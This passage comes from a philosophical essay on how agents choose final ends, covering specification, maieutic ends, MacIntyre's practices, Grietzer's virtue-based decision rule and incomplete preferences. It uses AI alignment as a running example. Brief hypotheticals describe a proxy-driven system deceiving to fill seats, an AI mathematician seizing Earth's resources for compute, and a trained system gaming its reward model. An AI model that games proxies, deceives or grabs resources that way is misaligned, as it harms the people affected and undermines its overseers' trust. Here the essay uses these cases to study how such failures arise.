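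So the third draft is longer. Each season the theatre will stage at least two plays about things the town has lived through, with the agreement of the families they portray. It will put on shows that children can enjoy and that people on low wages can afford, and it will use the remaining evenings to pay for all this. The manager can now rank next year's proposals and start looking for means to these ends. The tribute bands are back, but only to fund the rest of the programme, so once the season has paid for itself, a fuller house on band night is no reason to drop a new play. She had also wanted to keep every Saturday for new writing, but she gives up that end to fit the others, because Saturdays bring in the money.

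A draft specification of her end, serving the town, can fail in two ways. "Keep the heating bill down" would fit with everything else she wants, but it doesn't specify that end because it isn't a way of serving the town. "Put on what most people will pay to see" is arguably a way of serving the town, but she rejects it because it conflicts with something she holds more firmly.

The third draft has weaknesses too. It lets a family suppress a true story, and next year the manager may decide that this is a mistake. The encyclopedia article on practical reason concedes that this sort of reflection has no straightforward criteria of success and that it is often unclear when it is finished. Richardson accepts that it has no fixed stopping point. In a passage that Garver quotes, Richardson says that "the sovereign deliberator", rather than some ultimate principle, declares closure.

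But she can act well without finishing. In a dissertation on Aristotle, Jagannathan argues that deliberation can be rational without a fully determinate account of what the action is for, because experience can guide it. His example is a soldier who stands his ground and explains that this is the courageous thing to do when you are fighting for your country. The soldier has no theory of courage, but he can tell that this is still a battle and not an orderly retreat, so he knows that the generalisation applies.

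"Fill the seats" is exact, so the system can pursue it without thinking about what the theatre is for. In that respect, a precise proxy can leave an agent worse off than a vague purpose, which at least leaves an obvious question to answer. If the system did try to specify its target further, every draft would pass the test of fit, because the system has nothing like the Christmas show or the widow for a draft to conflict with.

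### The aim of having an aim

Specification starts from an end that somebody already has, however vague. Richardson also allows for giving up an end, as when a student who wants to be a doctor learns what doctors do and finds law school more attractive. But some people start with even less than the manager's three words. Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, a teenager who wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She settles on becoming a surgeon. In time she pursues surgery for its own sake, which makes it one of her final ends, even though she chose it because she wanted a career.

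Schmidtz calls her teenage aim a *maieutic end*, from the Greek for midwifery, and defines it as "an end achieved through a process of coming to have other ends". Wanting to find somebody to marry is another example. An obvious objection is that if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery looks like a mere means to having one, not a final end.

He answers by separating the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. By definition, we pursue a final end for its own sake, but that leaves open how we came to have it. He loves to write, for example, and may have encouraged that love in himself partly because universities hire people who have it. If the reasons for choosing and pursuing an end had to be the same, he could not want to go on writing after he retired, when it would no longer help his career, and he finds that implausible.

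The two kinds of reason also respond differently when circumstances change. If Kate pursued surgery only for prestige and stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. But when she stops looking for a career, it is because she has found one, and her reasons for operating on people are unaffected. She may still value having a career, but she doesn't need to act on that unless she is at risk of losing hers.

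A proxy splits these reasons between two parties. The theatre had reasons for choosing the seat target, and the system pursues the target without them. Kate chose surgery in the past, but she did so for her own reasons, and if it turns out badly she can reconsider what to aim at. The system can't do this, because it was given a target the theatre had already chosen and never had to work out what to aim at.

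Kate can't choose a career just by consulting her desire to have one, since any career would satisfy it. Schmidtz therefore suggests comparing ends by how much they would give her to live for. She enjoys jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never make her feel good at something the way surgery does. A pursuit should be hard, though not overwhelming, and it helps if other people depend on it. He compares this advice to "buy low, sell high", which describes success without giving a procedure for achieving it. If no option stands out, staying undecided eventually becomes worse than choosing imperfectly, and it is then rational to pick one and hope to grow into it. He notes that the same is true of buying a car, and we still think people can choose cars rationally.

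### Whether anything is left unsupported

This seems only to move the problem. If we choose final ends for the sake of maieutic ones, what do we have those for? Schmidtz builds three models to deal with this, each extending the last. The links are:

1. Pursuing an instrumental or constitutive end serves a final end. Kate studies anatomy in order to be a surgeon.
2. Choosing a final end achieves a particular maieutic end. By choosing surgery, she settles on a career.
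3. Achieving a particular maieutic end is a way of finding something to live for, which Schmidtz treats as the overarching maieutic end.
4. Finding something to live for helps her to survive, because it strengthens her will to live.
5. Surviving allows her to pursue her final ends.

The simplest model stops after link 3 and takes the wish for something to live for as given. This goes further than Russell allowed, since it explains how nearly all final ends could be rational choices, but it leaves one "loose end", an end that nothing in the model justifies. The next model adds link 4 and takes survival as given, on the grounds that biology gives it to us. Schmidtz isn't satisfied with this either, because our attachment to survival varies in strength and can decay if we find nothing to survive for. The last model adds link 5 and closes the circle. We start from survival, but he compares it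 to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind, rather than to a foundation that must keep supporting everything else.

In Schmidtz's circle of reasons, Kate wants to practise surgery for its own sake, so the circle avoids the complaint against Aristotle's loop of ends, which was that a person in it might want nothing for its own sake. Schmidtz also says the circle isn't vicious, because each link is a claim about the world that could be false. That is a fair defence, but it means the circle depends on every link being true, and the fourth is probably the weakest. Plenty of people seem to cling to life without having much to live for, and a new purpose might add little to their chances of survival. Schmidtz accepts that the argument can't get started for somebody with no desire to live, unless another desire, such as to be happy or not to be bored, can take its place.

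He also thinks that once every link has a justification, no question remains about the chain as a whole. That seems to me slightly too strong.

Suppose a man's feud with his neighbours gives him something to live for. All five links in the chain may hold for him, but we can still ask whether he ought to live like that. Schmidtz aims for less than his remark about the chain suggests. He wants to show that final ends can be rational as choices, and says this leaves open whether they are rational as ends.

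### Why it helps to have final ends

Frankfurt (1992), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, argues that while a means gets its value from the end it serves, having a final end is also useful because it gives your activity a point. If you wanted nothing for its own sake, you would have nothing to do that mattered to you. The manager's third draft gives her scripts to read, families to visit and budgets to balance. All of these are means to a good season, but having that end also benefits her by giving her such work to do.

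So the amount of good an end would achieve isn't the only thing to consider when choosing it. Schmidtz quotes Frankfurt's example of somebody who could do a great deal of good merely by pressing a button. Frankfurt says that a life in which this was the only meaningful activity would be less meaningful than one devoted to a less valuable end that required complex and varied work. The example concerns what it would be like to have nothing else to do, and isn't an argument against pressing the button.

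Only people who care about the end for itself get this benefit. Schmidtz says that a student who wants to be a philosopher seems to have something to live for, while one who says she only wants to be happy seems to need something to live for. When Kate's husband dies, her devotion to him no longer gives her somebody to live for, but she can't simply transfer it to another man, as she could if her husband had been a means of filling her life.

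Frankfurt's account therefore requires an agent to care about something before it starts to choose. Schmidtz quotes Frankfurt as saying that nobody can inquire into how to live without already caring about some things. An unexplained proxy gives an agent a task without a reason to care about it. A person might come to care anyway, because filling a theatre is complex and varied work. A box-office clerk could make raising the attendance figure his main purpose in life. He would have the benefit that Frankfurt describes, but that would not show whether full seats were good for the town.

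### Ends that fit together and are still bad

Richardson's test has a similar weakness. If the manager gets tired, she might decide that the mining play was self-indulgent, stop reading new scripts and let the actors who complain move elsewhere. After two years, everything she wants would fit perfectly with filling seats. Her ends would have become more coherent at every step because she got rid of whatever didn't fit, and the test of fit doesn't distinguish this from learning.

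Richardson can reply that her firm judgments about particular cases should have stopped her. But those judgments were also her own, and she gave them up. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter critical of the Humean view, adds that some desires may be so ingrained that we mistake them for part of the world and never question them. Philosophers call the process of adjusting principles and judgments until they agree *reflective equilibrium*. In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Millgram doubts that we can rely on it to produce comprehensive change. He leaves open how much criticism from within can achieve, and recalls Nietzsche's thought that a value may eventually undermine itself, as when people trained in intellectual honesty begin to question the value of honesty.

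Schmidtz has a test that goes beyond fit. A chess grandmaster may be completely satisfied with a life of chess because he has lost the capacity to find anything else important, and we can criticise his choice if another life would have given him more to live for. The same criticism applies to the tired manager, but not to a cruel man whose cruelty keeps him busy and fulfilled. To object to him, we need to consider the people he hurts, and these accounts don't guarantee that he will care about them.

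The regress also comes back in a new form. If a specification is good because it fits the manager's other ends, we can ask what makes those ends good, and if Frankfurt is right, she already cared about some of them before she chose anything. This is a problem only for someone who wants to justify all her ends at once from nothing. The manager can question any of her ends while relying on the others, and later question those. To begin, she needs a few things she cares about and the ability to revise them, which is much less than a specified final good.

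Garver thinks that people sometimes have practical motives for exempting ends from argument. Sidgwick and John Stuart Mill, he says, wanted to protect people from having to defend their way of life in public. Others may fear that if reason can support an end, it can also overturn that end later. The theatre's board could feel this way about its system, since a system able to reason from full seats to a better purpose might also reason to a worse one. A system with a fixed target is easier to predict, but someone else then has to notice problems like that of the widow at the bus stop.

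## Acting well in a practice instead of aiming at an outcome

The manager's third draft is still a list of things she wants to bring about. Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (2026) makes the stronger claim that "rational people don't have goals" and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. He uses "goal" to mean an outcome that an agent values separately from whatever it does to get there. He calls an agent *consequentialist* if, roughly, it evaluates means and outcomes separately and usually chooses based on the outcomes. The seat-filling system fits this description because it would count a seat it filled by advertising a star it never booked as much as any other.

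Most of what people care about doing is hard to describe as either a ritual or a means to a result. A novelist revising a chapter wants the manuscript to get better, so she isn't performing a ritual. But if all the value lay in results, two friends talking openly would only be producing something else, and it would be hard to say where the good of friendship is. Grietzer argues that people in such activities are trying to take part well in something that continues. He calls this a *practice*, a network that develops and sustains itself and consists of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. His formula for how people act in one is "promote x x-ingly". An honest person promotes honesty honestly. A manager promotes theatre theatrically when she stages a new play so good that a young writer in the audience goes home and starts writing one, but not when she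 pays for good reviews.

### Chess for candy

The idea of a practice comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). *On the implications of the practice – institution distinction*, a paper on business ethics, quotes his definition of a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people achieve goods that belong to the activity, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what is good in it. MacIntyre counts the arts, the sciences, games and family life as practices.

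Prismatically's *After Virtue / Alasdair MacIntyre* (2019) reproduces MacIntyre's best-known example. A clever seven-year-old wants candy but doesn't want to learn chess, so an adult offers him 50 cents' worth of candy for each weekly game and another 50 cents' worth if he wins. As long as the child cares only about the candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time he may come to enjoy the strategic imagination and competition of chess, and if he cheats then, he defeats only himself.

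Candy is an *external good* of chess because it is connected to the game only by circumstance, and there are always other ways to get it. The player's strategic skill is an *internal good* because people can get it only from chess or a game like it, and can recognise it only through the experience of playing. A practice can have more than one kind of internal good. *Missing the point?* (2026) explains that the internal goods of portrait painting include both excellent portraits and the life of a painter.

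Ticket sales are an external good of theatre, because the building could make the same money from tribute bands or conferences. A system that pursues sales is like the child who plays for candy, except that it cannot come to enjoy the game. People can also shift from valuing an activity to valuing its external rewards, as when a player who loved chess comes to care mostly about her rating. Philosophers call this value capture.

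MacIntyre thinks practices need external goods, because no practice survives for long without an institution to raise money and hand out pay and status. But the institution's pursuit of these things always threatens the practice. A chess club might raise its fees to attract stronger members and climb the leagues, even though this harms the ordinary players it was set up for. So the theatre is right to watch its ticket sales to see whether it can go on staging plays, but sales don't measure how good the plays are.

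### Good mathematics

Grietzer's main example of a practice is research mathematics, as Terence Tao describes it. In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Tao lists 21 qualities that mathematical work can have, including insight, rigour, beauty, usefulness and clear exposition. Mathematicians don't agree on how to weigh them, and a field can suffer if it pursues only one or two, for instance by finding ever shorter proofs of classical results without producing anything new. But Tao notices that work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in others.

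Tao illustrates this with Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Paul Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured it, and Endre Szemerédi proved it. His proof was very hard to follow, but one of its tools, the regularity lemma, turned out to be useful in many other problems. Hillel Furstenberg found a completely different proof, and his methods led to further theorems. Tao and Ben Green drew on several of these lines of work to show that the prime numbers also contain evenly spaced sequences of every length. Tao concludes that the quality of a piece of mathematics depends partly on how it fits with other good mathematics, and that mathematicians have an "undefinable sense" that some work is "on to something".

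In Grietzer's account of a practice such as mathematics, excellent work is excellent partly because it builds on earlier excellent work and partly because it tends to bring about more. He compares this to health. A healthy tiger's body maintains itself, so the tiger will probably still be healthy in five minutes. This self-maintenance is essential to being a healthy tiger but doesn't fully define it, because a healthy human's body also maintains itself.

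This also changes how we might decide what is worth valuing for its own sake. If freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, a typical consequentialist will suspect that we value it only as a means to those things. Grietzer takes the same connection as evidence that freedom is a genuine excellence. He points out that defenders of quantum physics often mention the technology it led to without meaning that the technology is its only value. But such a connection can't be enough evidence on its own, because money helps bring about most of what people value, including more money, and few people conclude that it is worth having for its own sake.

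Tao's essay also supports the "no goals" claim less than it might seem to. Tao calls the idea of a single underlying quality a "tentative conjecture", and he refers to mathematicians' "common goal of greater mathematical progress and understanding". Grietzer accepts that one could split Tao's account into a function that scores achievements and a theory of what causes them, but he thinks the split would be artificial. That is a judgment about how best to read Tao, and mathematicians could behave exactly as Tao describes while aiming at an outcome.

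### When good work is also the best policy

A practice works in this way only if it meets what Grietzer calls the *material efficacy condition*. In ordinary circumstances, the allowed action with the highest quality by the practice's own standard must also come close to maximizing the expected total quality of future actions, compared with the other allowed actions. This quality must also correlate with many smaller things that people already value, such as clear exposition and strong theorems.

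The condition compares mathematical actions only with one another, so it doesn't matter that marrying an heiress and endowing fifty professorships might do more for mathematics than any theorem. Some qualities fail the condition. Shockingness in theatre probably does, because each shocking show makes its audience harder to shock. Grietzer accepts exceptions even in mathematics. If a billionaire promised $100 billion for research on condition that Jacob Lurie, an eminent mathematician, did some long division by hand, the most useful mathematics he could do would not be the best.

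A more realistic exception may be coming. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, says that the goals of mathematics, such as solving problems, building theories and training students, have historically advanced together, so mathematicians could use one or two of them as proxies for the rest. He expects the goals to stop advancing together if AI tools pursue the proxies hard enough. Even before AI, he says, mathematicians knew that "solve as many unsolved problems as possible" was an inadequate goal, because pursuing it produces many incorrect solutions. Formal checking by computer can catch these, but a correct proof may still be one that nobody understands. A public database of problems posed by Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, a substantial number of which no expert has volunteered to check.

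Tao's argument applies only if AI tools become able to do a reasonable share of research, and much of it is a forecast. It also doesn't refute Grietzer, who could reply that a proof nobody understands isn't excellent mathematics. But it suggests that mathematics may have met the efficacy condition partly because proofs were scarce and hard to write. If so, mathematics could stop meeting that condition.

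### The decision rule

Kindness and honesty concern how a person does everything else, so unlike mathematics they have no field of their own. Grietzer calls them *adverbial practices* and offers a first attempt at a rule for them. Each possible action gets a rating for its "x-ness", such as its kindness or honesty. The agent then adds two utilities. The first has an upper limit and depends on the x-ness of the action. The second has a lower limit and depends on the total x-ness the agent can expect from its own later actions.

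He gives no numbers, so suppose that honesty *h* runs from 0 to 10, that *F* is the total honesty expected from later actions, and that the agent maximises

*U* = *h* + 4*F* / (*F* + 100).

The second term can approach 4 but never reach it. Suppose a journalist asks the manager about the mining play, whose programme note wrongly claimed the speeches were real. She can answer in full. She can also answer truthfully but more briefly, and use the time she saves to work on a rule requiring programme notes to state what is invented. Or she can deny the mistake, which would help her win a national post where she would answer thousands of questions honestly.

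| Option | Honesty now (*h*) | Expected future honesty (*F*) | Utility of the future | Total (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 9 | 100 | 2 | 11 |
| Answer briefly and write the rule | 8.5 | 300 | 3 | 11.5 |
| Deny the mistake | 1 | 9,900 | 3.96 | 4.96 |

She gives the brief answer because she loses half a point of honesty now and gains a full point from the future. She won't lie, because the lie would lose 8 points and gain less than 2. Even an unlimited amount of future honesty couldn't raise the lie's total above 5. If she added up all the honesty she expected, without limits, lying would have the higher total, 9,901 to 308.5.

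The agent in this example still maximises something, so "no goals" can't mean that it has no utility function. Grietzer accepts that a utility function can describe such an agent, but says it has to be an unnatural-looking one, in which the quality of the action counts directly. He also suggests a fuller version with a third term for the x-ness of other people's future actions.

The rule is better at preventing one big lie than a long series of small evasions. Its limits apply to each decision separately, so the manager could give up half a point every week, always expecting to be more honest later, and never become so.

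### Where a practice stops

A mathematician is surely doing mathematics when she writes a proof. Grietzer asks whether she is still doing it when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. The same question arises for an AI mathematician that searches the web for papers, or "harvests Earth for compute", meaning that it uses the planet's resources for its calculations. If harvesting Earth counts as doing mathematics, the instruction to promote mathematics mathematically doesn't rule it out.

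People who use the idea of a practice differ on what it includes. *On the implications of the practice* takes MacIntyre to include buying boats and selling the catch in the practice of fishing, but to treat employment as a feature of institutions. On that reading, selling tickets is part of the practice of theatre even though the money is an external good.

Grietzer thinks that practices have natural boundaries but admits the issue is not simple. He suggests pairing each practice with *support practices* that supply what it needs and have standards of their own. A good couples' therapist supports a relationship without being part of it, and a good fundraiser supports a theatre. But he points out that support practices can have the same problem, since a devoted AI therapist on Mars might harvest Earth to help one married couple. He answers that the adverbial practices must govern all the others,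 so that whoever gathers resources does it carefully, kindly, peacefully and honestly. If that is right, the protection comes mainly from these virtues, and a love of mathematics without them would not be enough to make a system safe.

### When practices conflict

The youth theatre and the new writers both want the room on Saturday afternoons. A manager who follows Grietzer's virtues will listen to both sides and lie to neither, but she still won't know who should get it. The virtues can also conflict. A true play about the foreman might be honest and also cruel to his widow, and a rule that scores honesty and kindness separately gives no way to weigh one against the other. Grietzer defers the question of how the virtues fit together.

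MacIntyre may have more to offer here. An abstract on the website For Work / Against Work describes his concepts as a teleological theory of how goods should be ordered, meaning one that orders them by what they are for. That helps when goods conflict, but it also brings back something like the ultimate aim that Grietzer wanted to do without.

Practices can also harm people who take no part in them. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) observes that mathematicians judge good mathematics mostly by mathematical standards, without considering its effects on society. It proposes that good mathematics should have at least one of the usual merits and none of the ethical faults it lists. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes teaching students that the pursuit of mathematical beauty can lead to harmful work. People without experience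 of a practice can't, in MacIntyre's view, judge its internal goods, but they can judge what it does to them, so the widow can object to the poster at her bus stop without knowing anything about theatre.

### Is excellence another unstated target?

Grietzer doesn't think anyone has to define excellence in advance, even though "make excellent theatre" sounds as vague as "serve the town". People refine the standard by trying to meet it and seeing what others can build on. He compares this to natural selection, with the practice selecting among many attempts, so that its future doesn't depend on one person's theory. This only works if people influence the practice by doing good work in it. If scientists spread what they believed to be true through bribery and threats, science could no longer sort good ideas from bad ones.

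This resembles the specification of ends, but adds a check from outside the agent. The tired manager made her ends coherent by giving up everything that conflicted with filling seats. If she belonged to a living practice, she might notice that writers no longer sent her scripts and that other theatres had stopped borrowing her ideas. But the check isn't reliable because, as Grietzer concedes, some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread themselves. For example, a successful run of tribute bands brings in an audience that wants more tribute bands, and agents who can supply them.

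### Can a consequentialist take over the view?

A consequentialist might accept nearly everything so far as good advice. If people promote mathematics best by doing good mathematics, then someone who wants as much good mathematics as possible should do good mathematics too. Grietzer partly agrees. He imagines a government that sets up a secret police to kill opponents of democracy and increases the force's funding whenever it reports finding one. The police will probably become a threat to democracy, so even someone who only wanted to maximise democracy would do better to promote it democratically.

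Grietzer's main reply is that the consequentialist has no clear quantity to maximise. If Aristotle's philosophy is among the best ever, should we fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece, each producing it again? Should the copies count for less because they are alike? He thinks these questions have only arbitrary answers, and that a philosopher trying to write good philosophy never has to face them. This is a strong objection to maximising total philosophical excellence, but it has less force against a consequentialist who wants people's lives to go well and values philosophy as one part of that. Somebody also has to decide how to divide money between philosophy and hospitals, and a philosopher's sense of good philosophy won't settle that.

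The two views give different advice mainly in unusual cases, such as Lurie's long division. It would score close to zero as mathematics, so if the decision rule applied to mathematical excellence, he would have to turn down the $100 billion. That seems absurd, whereas the manager's refusal to lie seems right. Grietzer could answer that he designed the rule for virtues such as honesty, and that Lurie's afternoon of arithmetic would be fundraising rather than mathematics. That answer is reasonable, but it means the limits in the rule don't explain why the manager should refuse. The reason seems to be that lying, unlike long division, wrongs somebody.

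### From argument to training

Grietzer argues that agents of this kind would be unusually stable under reinforcement learning. If an honest act succeeds and also leads to more honesty, training that rewards the success will strengthen the honesty too. He supports this with reasoning and analogies but reports no experiment on an AI system. A reader commenting at The Gradient, which published the essay, asks what excellence would be for a machine, and why it should match human virtues rather than "diverge or goodhart".

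His appendix sets out what would have to be true for the training to work. Developers would reward x-ness, with a limit on the total, and four conditions would have to hold:

1. Rewarding some acts that rate highly for x-ness must make the system more likely to perform others in new situations.
2. Acting x-ingly must usually build up resources for more of the same, so that seeking general power first has little advantage. A would-be great actor could become President of the United States and then ask famous directors for parts, but she could also start at a regional theatre, act well, and be invited to work with better directors.
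3. The system must be able to become more capable without losing x-ness, as a kind engineering manager can get better at managing without becoming ruthless.
4. Developers must be able to use the trained system to build a new reward model that human experts judge to be closer to what they mean by x-ness, and then repeat the process.

A language model would most likely produce the ratings, so this design also relies on a proxy, and the system might learn to produce whatever that model rates as honest. The fourth condition is meant to correct such errors, but it works only if the experts can spot them. In *Virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund, Grietzer planned to spend three to four months developing the theory and starting to "substantiate" it empirically. Until such work produces results, the four conditions are hypotheses about how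 training might go.

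## Choosing without a complete ranking of the options

The manager's third draft settles most of next year's programme, and her experience of theatre helps her recognise a good play. But she can't learn from either how to weigh artistic worth against service to the town, so she will still find some programmes impossible to rank. Standard decision theory counts this as a failure of rationality, because it requires her to be able to compare every pair of options, even if she has no final good.

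### The axioms and what they prove

Decision theorists write *X* ≽ *Y* when an agent finds *X* at least as good as *Y*. If *Y* ≽ *X* holds as well, the agent is indifferent between the two. If it doesn't, the agent strictly prefers *X*, which they write as *X* ≻ *Y*. Two axioms govern these comparisons:

- *Completeness*: for any *X* and *Y*, *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X* (or both). The agent can compare any two options.
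- *Transitivity*: if *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z*.

A *representation theorem* proves that numbers can describe any preferences that obey certain axioms. For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough. Let *u(X)* be the number of options on the list that *X* is at least as good as, counting *X* itself. If *X* ≽ *Y*, then by transitivity *X* is at least as good as everything that *Y* is at least as good as, so *u(X)* ≥ *u(Y)*. If *X* is strictly better, its count also includes *X*, which *Y*'s count does not, so *u(X)* is higher. Completeness makes every pair comparable, so *X* ≽ *Y* exactly when *u(X)* ≥ *u(Y)*. An agent who always picks the option she ranks highest therefore maximises *u*, even if she doesn't have *u* in mind.

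Most choices involve risk, and the standard theorem for such choices adds two axioms. *Continuity* requires that if you prefer *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, you prefer a gamble between *X* and *Z* to *Y* when the chance of *X* is high enough, and prefer *Y* to the gamble when that chance is low enough. *Independence* requires that if you prefer *X* to *Y*, you also prefer a gamble with some chance of *X* to the same gamble with *Y* in place of *X*. An agent who obeys all four axioms ranks gambles as if by expected utility.

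Older versions of utility theory treated utility as a final good. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, the philosopher Adrian Piper explains that classical utility theory took utility to be happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of desire, and treated every particular end as instrumental to maximising it. Deep friendships might always bring happiness, but on this theory a person pursues them only because they do. The modern theorem doesn't require any of this. A person with several final ends and no final good can have a utility function as long as she can rank every combination of those ends. The function summarises her ranking and isn't another thing she wants.

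Nobody can write down everything the theatre cares about, and the theorem doesn't seem to offer a way to avoid using a proxy. A system that obeys the axioms has a utility function without anybody having to write one, but Neth argues that, because the axioms allow any function, a system could obey them all and still kill everyone. He also considers requiring the system to learn our preferences, but under suitable assumptions that is equivalent to learning our utility function, so it seems no easier than constructing a proxy.

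The seat-filling system already satisfies completeness and transitivity, and finds this easier than the manager does precisely because it considers only one thing.

### Two programmes and a slightly worse one

Suppose the manager scores three possible programmes out of 10. Programme A is mostly new plays. Programme B gives more evenings to the youth theatre and to a tour of the villages. A-minus is A with a weaker lead actor.

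| Programme | Artistic worth | Local service |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
| A-minus | 8 | 3 |

She prefers A to A-minus because A is better in one respect and equal in the other. She can't rank B against either of them. Her preferences are transitive but *incomplete*, which means she leaves some pairs unranked without considering the two options equally good.

This differs from indifference. If she were indifferent between A and B, then by transitivity she would prefer B to A-minus, which is A with a point taken off. But taking a point off A leaves her just as unsure how it compares with B.

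Incomplete preferences can still include many trade-offs. The manager might be certain that A is better than a programme scoring 10 for artistic worth and 0 for local service, although A has the lower artistic score. She can capture this by giving artistic worth a weight *w* and local service a weight of 1 − *w*. She then prefers one programme to another only if it has the higher total for every weight she finds reasonable, say from 0.3 to 0.7:

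- A totals 3 + 6*w*.
- B totals 9 − 6*w*.
- A-minus totals 3 + 5*w*.
- The 10-and-0 programme totals 10*w*.

A beats B only if *w* is above 0.5, and A-minus beats B only if *w* is above about 0.55, so both pairs stay unranked. The 10-and-0 programme beats A only if *w* is above 0.75, so she can rule it out.

An option is *maximal* if the agent prefers no other available option to it. Among A, B and A-minus, the maximal options are A and B, because the manager prefers A to A-minus. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and none of these programmes is. The economist Amartya Sen argues that rational choice requires only a maximal option. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he stresses that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. The manager's brochure goes to the printer on Friday. If she waited until she could rank A against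 B, she would have no season, which is worse than either programme. She can pick A or B, and her preferences give no grounds for calling either choice a mistake.

### Trading down

Choosing from the maximal set works well for a single decision, but a series of decisions can go wrong. Suppose the manager has booked A, and the touring company asks whether she would take B instead. B isn't worse than A, so she may agree. A week later the company offers her A-minus in place of B. A-minus isn't worse than B, so she may agree again. She has now exchanged A for the same programme with a weaker lead, and neither swap went against her preferences.

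*Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler, 2009) uses such sequences to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank options. An agent never ends up worse off by swapping options it is indifferent between, but it can by swapping options it cannot rank. A single choice is not enough to tell the two apart, because someone who picks B over A once might be indifferent between them or unable to rank them.

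The manager's swaps are a version of the *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent's own preferences allow and that ends in a certain loss. The best-known kind exploits cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when she can't taste the difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Starting with one lump, she will trade it for three, then trade three for two, and then pay a small sum to trade two for one. She ends up with one lump again and less money. Gustafsson argues that money pumps can support each axiom of expected utility theory.

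But the argument is weaker against incomplete preferences than against circular ones. The coffee drinker prefers each new cup to the one she is holding, so she can escape only by turning down something she prefers. The manager's preferences permit each swap without requiring it, so the manager can escape by refusing one at the right moment.

Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) offers a rule for when to refuse a trade. She must not choose anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down A when she swapped it for B, and A-minus is worse than A, so she refuses A-minus and keeps B. The rule never makes her act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

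The drawback is that what she may choose now depends on what she turned down earlier. A second manager with the same preferences, who also has B but was never offered A, may take A-minus. The first manager may not, although both are choosing between the same two programmes. Many decision theorists think that rational choice should depend only on what can still happen. To follow the rule, an organisation must also remember which options it refused, and it may lose that knowledge when its staff change.

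Sometimes she needs foresight as well. Suppose the company has a better version of A, scoring 10 and 3, but will offer it only to theatres that have first agreed to take B. If she refuses B, she ends up with A when she could have had the better version. Remembering what she turned down doesn't help, because she has turned down only B. She has to see in advance where accepting B could lead, and compare whole sequences of swaps.

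A manager who will never again swap B for A-minus has not thereby acquired a preference for B, so the rule does not complete her preferences one refusal at a time. The difference in her behaviour may be small, but it appears if she learns that A was never available because its lead actor had already signed for a film. She then hasn't turned A down and can accept A-minus. That news would not remove a real preference for B over A-minus.

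Thornley's main conclusion is that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility must follow a strategy that leaves them worse off than another they could have followed. Representation theorems establish what follows if an agent obeys the axioms. They don't show that an agent who breaks the axioms will lose anything, and the manager example shows how an agent can break completeness without loss.

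### Two meanings of preference

Michael Mandler argues in *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001) that rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both. Separating two meanings of "preference" resolves the apparent paradox.

A preference can be either a judgement that one option is at least as good as another or a disposition to choose. The manager's judgements are transitive but incomplete. Her dispositions to choose are complete, because she will do something whenever she faces a pair of programmes, even if she only keeps the one she has. But they may not be transitive, since she was willing to choose B over A and A-minus over B, yet would never choose A-minus over A. Nishimura and Ok (2018) combine both senses in a theory that gives an agent one relation for the easy judgements, which is transitive but can be incomplete, and another for choices, which is complete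 but can be intransitive.

The usual defence of the axioms may therefore rely on a change in what "preference" means. Completeness is plausible if preferences are choices, since we always do something, and transitivity is plausible if they are judgements. A further argument is needed to show that a single relation must have both properties.

A decision theorist could try to supply the missing judgements by asking the manager to compare every possible pair of programmes, including gambles between them, until her answers produced a complete ranking. This procedure goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, sees no guarantee that the answers would reflect anything significant. If the manager has no view about A and B, she can still say "B" to end the interview. A theory that required her to act on that answer would then require her to follow a preference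 she had made up under questioning.

### Would AI systems have to become coherent?

The same argument appears in predictions about AI. Developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and an agent that others can exploit is less competent than it could be. So, the argument goes, such systems will avoid exploitation and behave as if maximising expected utility. Neth notes that it is controversial whether AI systems can be modelled this way.

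Critics of the prediction doubt that immunity to money pumps is worth the effort. A pump works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the things being traded. Anyone in that position could also lie to the agent or threaten it, and perfectly coherent preferences do not protect against either. Exact expected utility maximisation also becomes computationally intractable once an agent represents the world in enough detail. Developers might do better to spend the same effort on teaching a system to recognise fraud.

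Institutions under strong competitive pressure also seem to survive with exploitable preferences. Three trustees voting by majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each trustee's own ranking is transitive. Company boards routinely vote by majority anyway, presumably because the risk of exploitation is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it. Continuity is a separate problem for money-pump arguments, because the closest thing to a money pump against agents who violate it causes no certain loss. It shows only that such an agent might pay a fixed price, such as a penny, to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of disaster.

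Even if these objections hold, training may well push systems towards coherence in the situations they meet most often, especially where people have tried to exploit them. But we couldn't predict much about what even a fully coherent system will do without knowing something about its aims. The coffee drinker's circular trades fit a utility function if the value of a cup can depend on when she holds it. So does any other behaviour, if we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else.

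### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, proposed in the 1950s that people often set a standard and choose the first option they find that meets it, instead of searching for the best one. He called this *satisficing*.

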